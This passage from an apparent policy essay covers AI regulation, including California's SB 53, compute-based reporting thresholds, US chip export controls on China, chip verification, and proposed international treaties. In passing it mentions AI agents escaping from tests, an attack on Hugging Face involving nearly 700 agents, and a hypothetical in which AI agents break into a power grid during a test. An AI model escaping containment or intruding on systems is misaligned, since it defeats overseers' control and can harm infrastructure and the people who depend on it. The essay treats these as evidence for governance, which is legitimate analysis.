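The objection that law-making is slow is stronger. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, SB 53 took effect 15 months later, and the first public summary of incident reports under it is not due until 2027. The audits in Illinois start a year after that. OpenAI, meanwhile, paused and resumed training twice in three months. A detailed safety rule written in 2024 would probably not have covered agents escaping from tests, and might have required precautions that are now useless.

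Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California's approach as starting with transparency to gather evidence for later rules. This is sensible given the uncertainty, if the evidence reaches people who can act on it. SB 53 keeps much of it confidential and excludes many near misses, which provide evidence with the least harm. Aviation investigators learn from close calls as well as crashes.

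Voluntary promises are quicker to make than laws, but companies can drop them just as quickly, as Anthropic did with its unconditional promise to pause. A law can leave the technical details to a regulator that updates them, and still require companies to keep records, report break-ins, admit an inspector they did not choose, and let that inspector publish. These duties change little from one model to the next, and OpenAI could have carried out all of them in June 2026 without knowing what its next model could do.

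## Limits on computing power and international agreements

Governments can use compute to control AI development while relying less on what developers tell them, because training a frontier model requires a large number of physical chips. Officials can count the chips, block their export and inspect the data centers that house them. Most serious proposals for an international limit on AI rely on compute for the same reasons.

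### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares compute with the other technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms, which people can copy almost for free. By contrast, outsiders can detect large numbers of chips, sellers can refuse to supply them, anyone can measure how much computing they do, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing their circuits.

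A large training run is hard to hide because it needs so many chips and so much electricity. Performing 10^26 operations in 100 days would take roughly 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, assuming that each runs at 40% of its top speed. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw around 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes.

Sastry and his co-authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI, thought governments could use computing power to see who is developing advanced AI, to influence who gets to develop it, and to enforce rules. They disagreed about which of these uses would be desirable. They also warned that a specialised model may be dangerous even if it needed little computing power.

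### Reporting thresholds and how they age

The simplest control is to require developers to report any training run above a certain size. President Biden introduced such a requirement in October 2023 for runs above 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold to define a frontier developer. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

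Lawmakers like thresholds on training compute because a developer can estimate its compute before training starts, when nobody can test the model yet. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a model that first took C operations to train can be matched after t years by one that takes C/g^t.

| Years later | Compute for the same ability, if efficiency triples yearly | If it improves sixfold yearly |
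|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

After three years, a developer could match the original model without reaching even the European threshold. In the sixfold case, it would need about one and a half times the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020.

The true rate is uncertain. In 2024, researchers, most of them at Epoch AI, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, nearly a threefold improvement each year. Their margin of error ran from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold in January 2025. Sixfold is above both estimates, but they predate the widespread use of AI in AI research, which may have raised the rate.

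A fixed threshold also covers more models as companies buy more chips. Ordinary models begin to exceed 10^26 operations, and regulators receive reports on models that are no longer near the frontier. The European Commission can adjust its threshold itself. In California, a state department will recommend changes every year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass them.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use compute only as a first filter, to decide which models deserve closer testing. This seems right. The developers with the most compute usually reach a new ability first, so such a threshold can still give early warning, though it can't keep the ability from spreading to smaller developers a few years later.

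### Compute used after training

Compute thresholds worked best when nearly all of a model's ability came from one very large training run. In September 2024 OpenAI showed that its o1 model solved more problems from a mathematics competition when it had more compute to reason before answering. A developer can now improve results by letting a model reason for longer, or by running many copies and choosing the best answer. SB 53 counts the compute used for reinforcement learning and other later changes to a model, but not the compute used to run it.

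VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents were involved in the attack on Hugging Face. The scale of the attack depended on running hundreds of agents at once, which no training threshold limits.

Using compute after training also makes thresholds easier to avoid, because distilling a strong model's solutions into a smaller model may take far less compute than the limit. A regulator could count the compute used to produce the solutions, but would first have to find out where they came from.

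However, controlling chips becomes more useful if a model needs a lot of compute each time it produces its best results. Someone who stole such a model's weights would still need a data centre to get the most out of it. Export controls and customer checks can therefore restrict some uses that a training threshold does not cover.

### American controls on chips for China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the strictness of these limits several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export such chips to most of the world. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally repealed it in November 2026.

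In December 2025 Trump allowed sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but no longer its best. Each one had to pass through the United States for inspection and a 25% duty, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. In January 2026 *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, announced that BIS would consider licences for such chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. The Federal Register listed the conditions. Among them, a seller could ship China no more than half as many units of a chip as it shipped to American users, and the buyer had to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained banned.

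Chinese companies could still rent the banned chips in other countries. BIS had long advised that its rules did not apply to providing computing capacity, because this was a service and nothing was shipped to the customer. It reversed this position in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it calculates with. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's calculation that the limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

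The rule counts the combined capacity of data centres linked to share work, so a company can't avoid it by spreading one training run over several buildings. It also applies when someone else trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Data centres that already exceed the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Computing for recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt.

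The rule requires suppliers to ask foreign data centres who owns their customers and to keep records of the answers. If a data centre won't say, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences now, because BIS considers these countries likely routes for diverting chips. American companies there are exempt but must report every month.

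The new rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought existing law was not enough. The administration was also divided. dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* reports that BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was holding up stricter controls.

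On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping even the permitted chips to China, without giving a reason. It had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Three days later, Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would also accept selling it none. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that he had suggested allowing sales of Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they will no longer be the most advanced.

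### What the controls have achieved

The controls have hindered Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* quoted Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, as saying that the November rule "sets everyone back in China". Both men have an interest in looser controls, but companies' willingness to risk smuggling American chips also suggests that they cannot easily do without them.

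Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought into China. The Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, estimated in 2025 that they brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. According to a US indictment described by dpa-AFX, smugglers used hair dryers to move serial-number labels from real servers to dummies so that inspectors would not notice the real ones were missing. American authorities also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that was a large Nvidia customer, of diverting chips to China.

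The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, suggesting that their developers had trained them on banned Blackwell chips. The developers could have rented the chips abroad rather than smuggled them, and lawyers disagree about whether renting them was legal before November. If the finding is correct, the controls did not stop these developers from using the chips. It also suggests that Chinese developers still depended on American chips, so a ban with fewer gaps might slow them more.

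Even if it had no gaps, the November limit would weaken over time. On the assumptions used above, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. Three years later, 3.7 × 10^24 operations might produce the same ability, and the same chips could perform them in under five months. At the sixfold rate, they would need 18 days.

The main argument against the controls is that they encourage China to make its own chips. Chinese companies have worked harder on this since 2022, and Huawei's Ascend 910C is now good enough for many purposes, though slower than Nvidia's best. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that Trump made the same point in November, saying that if America doesn't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". China would probably have wanted its own chip industry anyway, so the controls may have affected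 the speed of this effort more than its direction. But the American government can't withhold chips that China makes itself, and it may not be able to count them.

The controls seem to have slowed Chinese developers and raised their costs without keeping them far from the frontier. Trump claimed in September that America led "by at least a year", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models, many of the best of which are Chinese, trail by about four months.

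### Checks built into chips and data centres

Paper records have failed to stop chip smugglers, but a chip could prove its identity electronically, using a secret key that its maker puts inside it. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. The test could show that a chip sold to Brazil is not in China, though it can't show exactly where the chip is.

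Checking what the chips are doing is harder. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that each chip occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights it is working on. The developer would give an inspector a log of its training runs, and the inspector would repeat small parts of them to confirm that they lead to the recorded fingerprints. The developer would have to explain any fingerprint that matched no declared run. Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If a company secretly used 1% of its chips for a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

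Sastry and colleagues discuss stronger measures, such as limiting how fast chips can communicate with each other, so that nobody can join thousands of them for one large training run, or requiring several parties to approve a run before the chips will carry it out. They consider some of these ideas far from ready. A system that lets a government switch off chips remotely would also attract hackers, who could use it to shut down a hospital's computers or a rival's data centre.

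### Proposals for international limits

In May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote on OpenAI's website that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. The proposed agency would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they released their models. OpenAI's leaders thought that tracking compute and energy use would help a great deal. They also mentioned an agreement to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year.

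They wanted the agency to leave less capable models alone, and suggested that companies voluntarily begin doing some of what it might later require. But they did not say who would inspect whom, or what would happen to a country that refused. The IAEA can only report a violation, and its members or the UN Security Council must then decide what to do. A forbidden training run is also harder to recognise than uranium, because the same chips can train a dangerous model or a weather model.

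The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction unless development stops, wants to go much further. In November 2025 its Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of the estimated compute for GPT-4, and require developers to report runs above 10^22. People could still use many existing models.

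To verify compliance, members would track chips from the factory onwards and put every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a facility that inspectors could monitor. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. The draft treaty would also ban research that makes AI training more efficient in dangerous ways, since better methods would let developers build increasingly capable AI without exceeding the compute limit. The research ban makes the treaty more consistent than one on compute alone, but also far more intrusive. MIRI's team acknowledges that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty.

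Employees of AI companies joined the calls for international limits in July 2026 with an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Employees could help verify compliance with any limit governments chose, because they may know about a hidden training run that satellites and electricity bills would not reveal. They would need whistleblower protection that covers more people than SB 53 does and works in China as well as in California.

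### Talks between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to much less than any of these proposals would require. Trump and Xi Jinping decided in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI, and after their summit in Washington in September both sides announced that its next meeting would be in November. They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The main difference is that the American one refers to "super intelligence", Trump's name for AI.

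The channel could help prevent a war over a misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid during a test, Beijing might think the US government had attacked it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such a break-in was not a government attack.

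Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that each country first needs a domestic system that makes its companies report serious incidents, and that the two must then agree on when to notify each other. The channel is of little use if either government doesn't know what its own companies have done. OpenAI took weeks to tell even Australia, a close American ally, about the Medicare breach.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reported that Trump spoke of minimal safeguards, but when reporters asked what these would be, he said the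 two leaders had not discussed definitions. The next day he announced that they would create "joint guardrails", again without details. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement included this.

It is unclear whether the dialogue held its promised November session separately from the leaders' meeting. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

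None of this limits how fast China or the United States develops AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation to set common rules, while the United States has rejected attempts to regulate AI through international bodies. Export controls make agreement even harder because China regards them as economic coercion. But enforcing them gives officials practice in tracking chips and questioning data centre operators, which a treaty would also require.

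### Cheating, surveillance and falling behind

Sceptics expect any limit to fail because a country could agree to it and then train a model in secret. As in the race between developers, the follower has the most to gain by cheating once the leader has slowed down. Supporters reply that inspectors only need to catch violations large enough to matter before the violator gets far ahead. Inspectors have a fair chance of detecting a training run that needs tens of thousands of chips for months.

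This reply is convincing only for the first few years. At the rates in the table, a run that needs 29,000 chips today would need about 1,100 after three years, or 134 if efficiency improved sixfold annually. A country could hide 134 chips in an ordinary office building. A limit on compute therefore provides only temporary safety unless governments also restrict research, as MIRI proposes.

Restricting research would make the second objection, about surveillance and power, much more serious, because officials can't enforce a ban on ideas without watching what scientists write and discuss. They can count chips without reading anyone's work, though monitoring chips could still reveal trade secrets or help a government spy on its citizens. Whoever controlled the supply of chips could also favour their friends. To reduce these dangers, Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing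 alone, developing ways to check compliance without seeing private data, reviewing controls regularly, and giving people procedures to challenge them. These safeguards will be harder to keep if gains in efficiency force regulators to lower the threshold every year, because they will have to watch more and more people.

A pause in AI development might give the lead to whoever ignores it. This is a strong argument against a country stopping alone, but a treaty could take effect only after both sides had signed it and inspections had begun. A country that stayed outside the treaty would still need chips, and the few companies that make the best ones are in the United States and allied countries. That advantage will shrink as China's chip industry improves.

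Bostrom's point about the size of a leader's advantage applies to countries too. If America is a year ahead of China, as Trump claims, inspectors would have some months to discover that China had not stopped, but if the lead is closer to four months, they would have only weeks.
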